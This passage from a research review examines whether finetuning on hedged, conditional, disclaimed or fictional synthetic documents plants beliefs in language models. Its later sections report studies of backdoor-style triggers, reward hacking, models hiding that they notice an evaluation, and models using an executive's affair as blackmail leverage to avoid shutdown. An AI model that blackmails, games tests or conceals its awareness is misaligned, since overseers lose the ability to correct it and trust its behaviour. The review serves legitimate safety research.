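No experiment on arXiv, where most of this research is posted, appears to train a model on hedged claims about the world and then test what it believes, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in a forum post. The closest evidence is the results on disclaimers, which might not apply to hedges for several reasons.

Hedges on every mention of a claim might survive finetuning better than a disclaimer above an article, because they leave no plain assertion to learn from. Each hedge also comes immediately before the claim, as in "may be 450°F", and its wording can vary from sentence to sentence, so it need not become as predictable as a fixed disclaimer.

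The next-token loss gives a reason for doubt. Suppose that the same words come before the blank in every document, and that f(v) is the share of documents in which token v comes next. The average loss at that position is

−Σ f(v) · log p(v),

summed over every possible token v. It is lowest when the model's probabilities p match the frequencies f. If every document says "The right oven temperature for a cake may be 450°F", then f is 1 for "450", and training pushes its probability towards 100%. Training on the flat assertion would do the same after the word "is".

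The choice of "may be" over "is" therefore carries the uncertainty, while the number stays the same. A model could learn to reproduce the hedged sentence perfectly, yet answer "450" with full confidence when a question asks for a number alone. If 60% of the documents instead gave 450°F and 40% gave 350°F, training would push the probability of "450" towards 60%, even if no document contained a hedge. A human reader may see doubt in both cases, but hedging changes the probability of "may be", while disagreement between documents changes the probability of each number. This argument is based only on the wording in the documents, so an experiment would have to show what the model predicts after "is", or in answer to a question.

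Success is also harder to define for a hedge than for a negation. If the training documents describe a claim as false, any rise in the model's belief is a failure. If they describe it as possible, some rise may be correct, especially if the model previously treated the claim as impossible. The hedge has failed if the model states the claim as fact or continues to reject it.

Two results give indirect evidence that models learn something from such wording. *It's All Training* (2026) examined small models trained on SYNTH, a synthetic dataset whose reasoning traces mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. It sorted the models' own traces by which kind of marker was more common, then checked the accuracy of the answers. In three of the four models, answers were less accurate when uncertain markers dominated. For example, the share of correct claims fell from 0.35 to 0.25 in a 350-million-parameter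 model, and from 0.50 to 0.41 in the most accurate one. These three models also made about 15% to 20% fewer claims in those answers.

The models had therefore learned to use the markers to indicate how reliable their output was. This does not show that a claim marked as uncertain in training stays uncertain in the model's answers. A model could learn that markers of uncertainty go with obscure topics, and use them correctly on average, without retaining how a particular document marked a particular claim.

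The other result comes from ordinary SDF documents, which assert their claims. Slocum and colleagues tested whether an auditor could discover the implanted claim by questioning the finetuned model. They told each model that it had recently learned something false and asked it what that was. Some models named the implanted claim, but about as often when told that the information was true. The models were apparently naming a topic that training had made prominent rather than recognising a falsehood. The web texts and masked tag in the standard recipe almost eliminated these disclosures.

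Asking the model whether it had any "surprising" or unconventional beliefs often revealed the claim. Words expressing surprise were much more common in the synthetic documents than in ordinary web text, and the researchers think this is probably why the question worked. They recommend that the model writing the documents not describe the claims as surprising, but they did not test the link by removing those words and retraining. A model might also call 450°F a surprising temperature for cakes because it has learned that most recipes use 350°F.

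If the explanation is right, the model retained the documents' tone well enough for a question to elicit it. But calling a claim surprising doesn't hedge it, since "Surprisingly, cakes need 450°F" asserts the claim as firmly as "Cakes need 450°F". The finding suggests that a model can learn how documents describe a claim. It doesn't suggest that such a description can make the model less sure of the claim.

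### Training models to hedge their answers

A model might learn that a claim is uncertain but still leave the uncertainty out of its answer. Chat models often sound equally confident whether or not they would give the same answer if asked again. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, finetuned three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters to hedge in line with their own confidence.

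They had each model answer 5,654 trivia questions ten times. For each answer, they calculated a confidence from the other nine:

C = 1 − (number of the other answers that contradict it) / 9.

They then matched C to a phrase, using research on how people interpret such phrases. "Impossible" covered values up to 0.1, "likely" 0.55 to 0.70, and "certain" values above 0.9. If a model answered "450°F" and six of its other nine answers agreed, C would be 0.67 and the training example would be "It is likely that the right temperature is 450°F". Another language model wrote the phrase into the sentence, and the researchers finetuned the original model on the results.

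Each model's score measures how well the certainty its answers express matches how consistently it gives them. A score of 1 means the two always match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. The original models scored 0.52 or 0.53, and prompting them to express uncertainty raised this only to between 0.55 and 0.59. After finetuning, they scored between 0.71 and 0.79. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points on any set.

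Scores were lower, at 0.59 to 0.73, when the training answers put the hedge in a separate sentence at the end, such as "It is likely". Eikema and colleagues suggest that a hedge within the sentence reads more naturally and is easier to learn. Hedges within the sentence might also work better in training documents, but the test measured only whether the models' hedges matched the models' confidence.

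This kind of training teaches a model to hedge according to how much its own answers vary, regardless of how its documents qualified the claim. Suppose a model trained on documents saying that cakes "may" need 450°F gives that temperature in all ten answers. The method would teach it to say "It is certain that cakes need 450°F". A model trained on documents that stated 450°F without qualification, but that still answered 350°F half the time, would learn to call 450°F "possible". The researchers point out that a model can still be confidently wrong.

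Some of the hedges read as denials. About a third of the 13-billion-parameter model's test answers used "impossible", because the model rarely gave the same answer twice. The same sentence could name a film's director and describe that person as unlikely to have directed it. A judge scoring belief might count that as a rejection of the claim, although the name was the model's best guess.

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) finetuned GPT-3 to state how confident it was, and concluded that the model had learned to express uncertainty it already had. Simple rules based on how difficult a question looked did not fully explain the results.

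Without such training, the hedges in a model's answers are a poor guide to its confidence. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that the confidence associated with a given phrase changed considerably when the models answered a different kind of question. If a finetuned model answers "probably 450°F", the "probably" may come from the training documents or from the model's usual phrasing for recipes. Asking the model from before finetuning the same question would help show which.

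### Hedged wording in the prompt

The wording of a test can also change the result, because models respond to hedges in the prompt without any training on them. van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (*On Fact and Frequency*, 2025) started with false statements about climate change and kept those that each model correctly labelled false, which left 181 for GPT-4o mini, 136 for Llama 3 8B and 110 for DeepSeek-V2 16B. They had another model reword each statement in six uncertain ways, including as a possibility, a condition, a question and a belief, and checked the rewordings by hand.

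The models changed their verdict on about 25% of the reworded statements. Most kinds of wording had similar effects, except that wording such as "It is believed that" changed the verdict about half the time. There was no significant difference between presenting a claim as possible and presenting it as probable.

A changed verdict was not necessarily a mistake. "Some people believe the earth is flat" is true, and a statement that something may be the case has no obvious verdict when the only options are true and false. The study also counted every answer other than "false" as a change, including replies that merely repeated the question. It therefore shows that hedged wording affects how models judge a claim, but not that they came to believe the falsehoods a quarter of the time. The experiment involved no finetuning, so it does not show what a model would learn from training on the same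 sentences.

Other experiments suggest that hedges affect models, but not always in the way their meaning suggests. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added expressions of confidence to statements and measured how well the models' probabilities matched their accuracy. Adding "possibly" improved the match more consistently than numerical wording such as "I'm 0% confident", perhaps because the numerical phrases are rarer in training data. But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in two Gemma chat models, though the word would be expected to increase it.

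Pretraining may explain some of these odd effects. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added 50 expressions of certainty, uncertainty or source to questions, and found that accuracy varied by more than 80% depending on the expression. On question-and-answer websites in a popular pretraining dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in the answers and expressions of certainty in the questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating these patterns. A phrase such as "I think it's" could then make a correct answer more likely because it resembles the start of a helpful reply, even though a human reader would take it as a sign of doubt.

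## Conditionals, fiction and pretence

A writer can make a claim conditional by stating that cakes need 450°F if the butter is frozen. This condition is about the world, and the model has to learn it as part of the claim. A developer can also train a model to answer 450°F only when its prompt contains a certain tag or instruction. This condition is about the model's input, and the model can respond to it without being able to describe it. Almost all the evidence from training concerns tags and instructions.

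### Conditions stated in a sentence

No published experiment appears to have finetuned a model on conditional sentences about the world and then tested whether the model kept the if-clause. Related studies put the conditional in the prompt instead. *Test, then Route* (2026), for example, examines how models carry out rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". The model sees the rule and eight worked examples before it answers, so the study doesn't show what a model would remember after training.

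The next-token loss may not teach a model that a claim depends on its condition. Training on "If the butter is frozen, the right oven temperature for a cake is 450°F" teaches the model to predict "450" when frozen butter is in its context, but doesn't train any prediction about soft butter. A model that learned "450°F for any cake" would have the same loss on this sentence as one that learned "450°F for frozen butter". Adding sentences that give 350°F for soft butter would favor learning the conditional version, because the model would then need the condition to predict the number. Word order may also matter. In "Bake at 450°F if the butter is frozen", the model predicts the number before it reaches the condition. Nobody seems to have tested the effect of either the added sentences or the word order.

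Some sentences with "if" don't make a conditional claim. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses "biscuit conditionals" such as "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", where the pizza is there whether or not anyone is hungry. Similarly, "If you're wondering, cakes need 450°F" commits the writer to the claim, so a model would be right to learn it as plain fact. People can also read "if" as "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection, and so conclude from the frozen-butter sentence that other cakes do not need 450°F. A training test should therefore include separate questions about frozen butter, soft butter and cakes in general.

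### Instructions to pretend

An instruction to pretend was the only wording that kept models from believing plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues put it in the system prompt of synthetic chats. The prompt set out the whole false universe context, labelled it as false, and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". When the researchers then removed the system prompt and questioned the model as usual, it did not believe the claims from any plausibility class.

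The same approach was less effective in documents. The researchers put a summary of the false universe at the top of each document, with an instruction to pretend it was true. This prevented belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered the scores when the model compared descriptions of the true and false worlds, but it did not fully prevent belief in more plausible claims.

The chat format alone cannot explain the difference. Synthetic chats without a warning implanted claims as well as documents did, as long as the researchers trained on both the user's messages and the replies. Chats with an ordinary disclaimer also implanted plausible claims.

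Slocum and colleagues think the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training then changes the part of the model that plays the role and leaves its usual truthful character alone. They offer this as the likely reason but did not measure it.

Contextual shadowing is another possible explanation, because the system prompt already contained the false facts that the replies used. Park and colleagues found the effect at every model size in their news experiments, even though nothing labelled the news as false or asked the model to pretend. They expect the same problem with textbooks, which often define a term and then use it.

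Shadowing could also explain the weaker result in documents, because a summary leaves many of an article's details unpredictable. A chat model may also follow a system prompt more closely than an instruction at the top of a document. To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the universe context in the system prompt, present it as true and leave out the instruction to pretend. If the model still failed to learn the claims, it would not have needed a separate role to avoid learning them. The distinction matters in practice because shadowing would protect the model only against details it could predict from the prompt, so new details in the replies could still become beliefs.

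### The masked document tag

The tag in the standard SDF recipe is instead meant to keep the belief but stop the model from bringing it up everywhere. Without the tag, a model with a false belief about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues explain that this happens because so many of the synthetic documents begin with the same topic that a general bias towards it helps the model predict them.

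They therefore start each synthetic document with a fixed tag, the word "DOCTAG" in angle brackets, and mask it. Masking a token means leaving its own penalty out of the loss. For a tag g and a document of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(x_t | g, x₁, ..., x_{t−1}).

The model never trains on predicting the tag, but the tag is in its context whenever it predicts a token of the document. The ordinary web texts in the mixture have no tag, so the model can learn to expect the claim's topic after the tag and ordinary text elsewhere.

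Belief can survive this because raising a topic and answering a question about it are separate steps. The probability that the model states the claim is roughly

p(topic | context) · p(claim | topic, context).

The tag mainly helps the model predict the topic. A user who asks about cakes has already given the topic, so only the second factor matters. Few of the web texts discuss oven temperatures, so training does almost nothing to teach the model to answer differently when the tag is missing. This breakdown is an interpretation, but it fits the results. With the masked tag and the web texts, the models mentioned the claims much less often in unrelated conversations, though still somewhat more than the original model did. They also continued to treat the claims as true.

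Masking also affected belief. When the researchers trained on the tag's tokens as well, belief fell, particularly in the comparison of the two worlds and in questions about indirect consequences. The reason is unclear. They also tried masking a summary of the document, its first third, or a user request that the document might answer. Some of these variants lowered belief.

A masked "false" tag would probably work no better than an ordinary disclaimer. The tag would be the same on every synthetic document, and the training data would not show the model what to say about the claim when the tag was absent.

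### A tag that states the fact

Sutradhar and Roger made the model's belief depend on the prompt. Ordinary SDF needs a new finetuning run for every set of false facts, and they wanted one model that would believe any fact placed in a tag. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, puts a masked tag that states the fact before each training document and mixes in ordinary chats, which make up about 6% of the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 10,280 false facts, which cover 31 subject areas. One of them is that NASA's Juno probe finds in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared. At test time, the researchers put a new fact in the tag and questioned the model as they would any chat model.

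The main model was trained on 1,025 facts, and a separate series of runs varied that number. The belief rate, which counts only answers that use the fact without citing the prompt, reached 0.65 on simple questions with 100 training facts. Each further tenfold increase added about 0.1.

Writing more documents about each fact helped less. In a test with 40 training facts, going from one document per fact to 500 raised the belief rate from 0.21 to 0.32. This makes sense if the model mainly learns to rely on the tag. Each new fact is a new example of a tag that predicts the text, while another document about the same fact mostly repeats an example the model has already seen.

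The condition was easy to lose. After training on documents alone, the model's belief rate with no tag in the prompt was 0.56 or higher, which is why the researchers added the ordinary chats. At the learning rate they chose, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level, but doubling the learning rate made the model believe facts without the tag. Belief with the tag was the same at both rates, so testing only with the tag would have missed the difference. If the test without the tag included facts from the training set, the result at the lower rate also supports contextual shadowing. The tag stated each fact in advance, with no instruction to pretend.

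Belief in the tagged facts was weaker under challenge than belief in facts taught by ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger compared the model with 25 ordinary SDF models, each trained on a single fact. One test used questions that presupposed the true fact. For example, when the tag stated that New York was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, a question mentioned the city's position on the Atlantic coast. The ordinary SDF models did better on these questions in all four plausibility classes.

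In another test, the user told the model that reliable sources contradicted it, then claimed to have checked authoritative references and told it to correct itself. In a run with 80 facts, the model still asserted the false fact after both rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt raised this to 55%, still lower than with ordinary SDF. Beliefs were weakest for egregious claims and for events after the knowledge cutoff.

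A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with about 90% of the tagged facts after training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts. But it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20% of cases, so it mostly treated the tag as a source. This is a failure for researchers who want the model to believe the facts, but closer to a success for writers who want an attribution to survive. However, the model did not have to remember the source, because it was still in the prompt.

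### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting resembles the instruction to pretend, but the training prompt asks for an unwanted behaviour, and developers remove the request when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt in training was "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without them.

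The researchers also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on a narrow kind of bad or odd behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, models trained to write insecure code may also give dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this broader effect on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour from each.

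The meaning of the prompt mattered. A prompt that described the model's code as often containing a subtle error worked, but a similar prompt that didn't mention the error did not. Tan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish as "Bob" and in capitals as "Alice", then used the names in inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

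They conclude that a good prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change in general. In support, *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites Wichers and colleagues, who found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour before training, the better it tends to suppress that behaviour afterwards. This explanation is close to contextual shadowing.

One experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closest to testing a stated condition in training. They finetuned a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code with a trigger string in the user's message, and 6,000 samples of secure code without it. The model learned to misbehave when it saw the trigger. Describing the model as evil in the training prompt did little to prevent this. A prompt that described it as evil "but only when an unusual token is in the user prompt", and as helpful otherwise, made the trigger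 much less effective. The wording of a condition can therefore change what a model learns. But this condition was an instruction about the model's own behaviour and accurately described the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model would remember a condition about something else, such as butter.

### When the suppressed behaviour returns

Inoculation can hide a behaviour without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset in which 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format, were mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary finetuning, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked in that format. When the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" was added during finetuning, most of the resulting models almost never did so. When the researchers restored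 that prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%.

Other prompts also brought the persona back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between training runs. With the request to be funny, some models never named Hitler and others named him in 90% of answers. A different training prompt asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

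Other work also suggests that models learn to respond to the wording of such a prompt more than to its meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained a special "quarantine" token. Prompts that negated the training prompt, or replaced the token with English synonyms, often still brought out the bad behaviour, though this varied widely between runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts restore a behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the training prompt produces. Adding "never" or "not" may change that state too little to prevent the behaviour.

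The experiment closest to false claims used the Obvious Lies dataset, which pairs trivia questions with confident wrong answers. The system prompt in training described the model as answering trivia incorrectly but otherwise being truthful. Dubiński and colleagues then asked unrelated questions to test for emergent misalignment. With the training prompt in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's lies and 11.6% after training on its own. Training on its own lies also removed the effect of prompts that resembled the training prompt or reversed its meaning.

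Including reasoning in the training text also reduced misalignment. After training on lies from a model that had not reasoned first, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 18.4% of the time. This fell to 3.1% when another model had reasoned before each lie and its reasoning was included in the training text. That reasoning can explain why the answer is wrong, for instance because the user wants an incorrect one, so DeepSeek-V3.1 does not have to infer this itself. But the rate was also low, at 6.3%, when the researchers removed the reasoning and left the empty markers around it, so the explanation accounts for only part of the reduction.

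These two differences may help explain why Anthropic researchers had better results with inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues note that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where the model reasons before writing its own answers. The Anthropic team did not restore the training prompt in those tests.

Slocum and colleagues likewise tested their pretending models after removing the system prompt. Nobody seems to have checked whether a later prompt that mentions role-play, or forbids pretending, would bring the false claims back. The comparison with inoculation is imperfect because GPT-4.1 could already speak Spanish before finetuning, whereas a model lacks the details of an invented world until a prompt or document supplies them. The inoculation experiments also measured models' behaviour, not their beliefs about the world.

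### Fiction

Models can learn from pretraining that something is fictional. Sutradhar and Roger asked the original Qwen3-8B whether various things were real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two words. On average, it gave famous fictional things such as Hogwarts a 0.2% probability of being real, against 99.4% for real counterparts such as Eton College. It gave only 0.8% to names the researchers invented, such as the "Ondari River", so a model may call something fictional because the name is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't explain the result for names as well known as Hogwarts.

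A likelier explanation is that reviews and encyclopedia articles state that Hogwarts is fictional, so the model doesn't have to infer it from the novels. If so, separate documents that discuss a story as a story could be more effective than a label on the story itself at teaching a model that the story is fictional. No experiment appears to have tested this by training a model on the same story with and without such documents.

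Realistic fiction can teach a model its content. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) wrote documents about invented events in the style of news articles, blog posts and other web pages. They trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% these documents and 95% ordinary web text, then gave them multiple-choice questions that a strong model could not answer without the documents. Accuracy rose with training, and it rose more in larger models. It rose least when they trained on structured lists of the same facts, even though the models had memorised most of the lists.

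Accuracy also rose, though slightly less, on questions about invented events that the researchers had left out of the training data. Either the models had learned something about what the invented events were generally like, or the events overlapped more than intended. Researchers studying labelled fiction would also need to hold out some events, or they could mistake this general gain for evidence that a model had learned a particular claim.

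The questions in *FictionalQA* also measure recall, not belief. Someone who has read the Harry Potter novels can answer questions about Hogwarts without believing it exists. To measure belief, Kirchenbauer and colleagues would have had to ask whether the events happened. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts fictional statements, such as definitions of words in the invented language Dothraki, in a separate category. A model may recognise them from training, but they are neither true nor false about the real world.

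Fiction also teaches models things unrelated to the events in a story. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two BERT models to find out what fiction adds to training. The one trained on fiction was better at predicting words such as "you" and "could", even in Wikipedia articles. The comparison measures only how well they predict language, so it doesn't show whether the models take the events of novels as fact.

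There is one sign that models may represent false claims from SDF a little like hypothetical ones, although the documents assert them. Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features, to analyse an adversarial probe of the kind that could pick out most implanted falsehoods. Some of the features that the probe used to identify falsehoods respond to hypothetical scenarios. Others respond to how normal a text seems, so the probe may partly have detected the unusual style of the synthetic documents.

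## Consequences for alignment experiments and belief editing

The loss of qualifiers helps an experimenter who plants a false belief and wants signs that it is false, from an unlikely name to an outright disclaimer, to have no effect. It hinders a developer who trains a model on fiction, or on accounts of errors and misconduct, and wants the model to learn that the stories are invented and the misconduct is wrong.

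### Test models with planted beliefs

Researchers can study a dangerous property before it appears by itself by training a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, and SDF is a common way to make one. According to Sutradhar and Roger, researchers have used such models to test auditing methods, and have planted beliefs as honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. For example, an experimenter might plant the belief that nobody reads a company's server logs, then see whether the model takes advantage.

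The test is informative only if the model behaves as it would if the belief were true. The disclaimer experiments suggest that models learn plausible claims even from documents that openly call them false, so a few clumsy documents are unlikely to spoil a planted belief. Far-fetched beliefs are less secure, since disclaimers did weaken them in Llama 3.3 70B.

A planted belief can also pass the usual tests and still not have the effect the experimenter wanted. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) planted the belief that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. They wanted to know whether this would protect a model that later learned to reward hack, as an inoculation prompt does. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, mixed equally with ordinary text. They then applied reinforcement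 learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect test cases, which the model could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran.

After training on the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and rated its own hacks more highly than the original model did. After reinforcement learning, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a regulatory violation. The four reward-hacking runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse. The five with neither documents nor an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

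Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between reward hacking and misalignment, and that this outweighed the reassurance. One document opens with a 2016 demonstration in which an AI drove a racing boat in circles to collect points, and presents it as a warning before arguing that finding exploits has become useful. Rejecting a link requires mentioning it, so this may be the association problem again, though the study did not test this by varying the wording. SDF did not override the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, but it could add new ones. In a control experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions, and models that learned to hack then took those positions.

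Finetuning also leaves traces that ordinary training may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) reports that training on a narrow subject creates strong biases in a model's activations, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. An auditing method could therefore succeed on a model organism by detecting these traces, then fail on a model that acquired the same belief gradually.

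Behaviour unrelated to the planted belief can change too. Sutradhar and Roger tested a scenario in which a model reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut the model down. The original Qwen3.6-27B used the affair as leverage in 121 of 240 runs. The version they trained with prompt-conditioned SDF and reinforcement learning did so in 33 of 240. Comparing a model organism with the original model can therefore mislead, and it is safer to compare it with one that had equivalent training but lacks the belief.

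### Beliefs that models recall but do not use

Researchers at Apollo Research reported a more basic difficulty in May 2026. Their finetuned models, mostly versions of the open model gpt-oss, answered direct questions about planted facts well. But in later tests, the facts often didn't affect the models' reasoning or actions because nothing in the tests prompted the models to recall them.

In the team's example, a model trained on documents stating that EU regulators prefer defensive programming might recall this when asked but ignore it while rewriting a program in TypeScript. Recall during tasks improved when the documents resembled the test more closely, for instance by stating that EU compliance requires a particular kind of error handling in TypeScript services. Putting the test prompts in front of the training documents helped most, but it made some models write like web pages and damaged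 them as chat assistants, so the team largely stopped doing it. In several experiments, three passes over a smaller set of documents worked better than one pass over a larger set, with the same total number of training tokens.

These remedies make a test less realistic. A document written to match the test may teach the model what to do in it, and a model that keeps bringing up a belief is a poor substitute for one that merely holds it. Without them, good behaviour is hard to interpret, since it may only mean that the belief never came up. A qualifier could also fail to come up. A model might correctly say, when asked, that a story was invented, and still act on the story in a task where nobody asks.

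### Studies of evaluation awareness

Some planted beliefs are about the test itself. A model that recognises an evaluation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention that it has noticed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

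Donnelly and colleagues used SDF to build a model that signals when it has noticed it is being evaluated. They finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 documents they wrote about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose "X100" models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the finetuned model on edited examples to stop discussing evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning while still using the symbol in its answers.

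The documents contained a condition (only during evaluations) and an attribution (only X100 models). The table shows how often the finished model used the symbol.

| Test material | No system prompt | Told it is an X100 model | Also told it is being evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 90.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 0.0% | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| WildChat, real users' conversations | 7.7% | 14.8% | 62.1% |
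| AgentHarm, harmful tasks with tools | 1.1% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Agentic misalignment scenarios | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

On exam questions, the model followed the rule without being told it was an X100 model, so the attribution did not confine the behaviour to the fictional models. The condition clearly mattered on HarmBench, where telling the model about the evaluation raised the rate from 5.0% to 94.3%. But the later training also rewarded the symbol in evaluations and penalised it in ordinary conversations, so the documents alone may not have produced either result.

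The bottom two rows show that the model rarely used the symbol in tasks that required it to act, even when the prompt stated that the task was an evaluation. For anyone using the symbol as a measure, its absence in these tasks is weak evidence that the model noticed nothing. Where the symbol does appear, researchers can use it as a label to test their tools against. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of interpretability methods, and none predicted the symbol consistently better than chance.

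The opposite approach is to plant the belief that a test is real. Sutradhar and Roger tried this in their blackmail scenario with a fact stating that the mailbox was a live corporate account. Without the fact, their trained 27-billion-parameter model called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little awareness of being tested to remove. The blackmail rate didn't clearly change, at 8 of 120 runs with a fact about real deployment in the tag and 13 of 120 with no fact. For facts about a model's own situation, Sutradhar and Roger claim only to have measured behaviour, because a model can go along with such a statement without believing it.

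### Replacing hazardous knowledge

SDF can also overwrite dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods, such as the wrong temperature for a step in making a toxin. The study that introduced SDF demonstrated this as a proof of concept. The loss of qualifiers helps the developer here, since the model should still learn a plausible falsehood when the documents contain small signs that they are artificial.

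The developer also has to consider people who try to recover the true version. They can tell the model that its training was false, try hundreds of prompts, or finetune an open-weight model again. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, plausible implanted claims mostly survived when the model was told that its training was false, and the models often represented implanted claims internally much as they represent genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were more brittle, and the models represented them differently, so the developer needs a plausible substitute.

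Using SDF to replace hazardous knowledge would also require overriding what the model learned in pretraining, and SDF failed to do this in Jose and Stastny's experiments. But they were trying to override an association between kinds of behaviour, and a single technical fact may be easier to replace.

The standard for success is higher than in a laboratory test of belief. If a model gives a false recipe nine times in ten and the true one the tenth time, an attacker still gets what they need, provided they can tell which is true. The method would also mislead honest users. A toxicologist with a legitimate question would get a confident wrong answer, whereas a refusal would at least have shown that something was missing.

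### Whether more capable models will keep qualifiers

No published experiment appears to have tested the same disclaimer on a series of models of increasing size. Disclaimers on plausible claims had little effect at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, and implanted claims were at least as firmly established in larger open models as in smaller ones. The next-token objective doesn't change with model size, which is a reason to expect the problem to persist in larger models.

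Other results suggest that it may fade. Larger Pythia models had a stronger tendency to learn less from sources with a bad record. In tests by Sutradhar and Roger, only the larger Qwen model mostly cited the prompt when it used a false fact. They suggest that better introspection could make beliefs harder to plant, though training on more facts might compensate.

Experimenters can't assume that a recipe that worked on Llama 3.3 70B will work on a much stronger model. Developers also can't count on labels that failed on weaker models to work on stronger ones.

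### Documents about how AIs behave

Some developers use synthetic documents to improve a model's behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves. They generated about 15 million documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to itself. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other, and each set made up about 1% of one model's training text. For another model, they removed most text about AI from the training data.

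The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. Some were based on articles and had been covered in the synthetic documents, and the rest were new and based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | New scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
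| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Part of the difference persisted after chat training. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

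Tice and colleagues did not test versions of either document set labelled as fiction, as synthetic or as a warning, so their study can't show whether such qualifiers would have changed the documents' effect. One result indirectly suggests that models can learn a rejection. Many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action, explains what is wrong with it and chooses differently. These frequent mentions of the action did not teach the model to take it. Similarly, Hu and colleagues found a small fall in reward hacking after training models on documents denying it. In both studies, the documents expressed the rejection throughout.

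In their experiments, two sets of fiction reduced misalignment much less than the article-like documents did. One set consisted of public-domain novels rewritten to include a kindly AI. Huckleberry Finn, for instance, gained a steadfast AI companion. The other consisted of 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. The fictional form may not be the reason for the weaker results, because the stories also had little to do with the test scenarios and used many of their tokens for plot and scenery, while the article-like documents described almost the same choices as the test.

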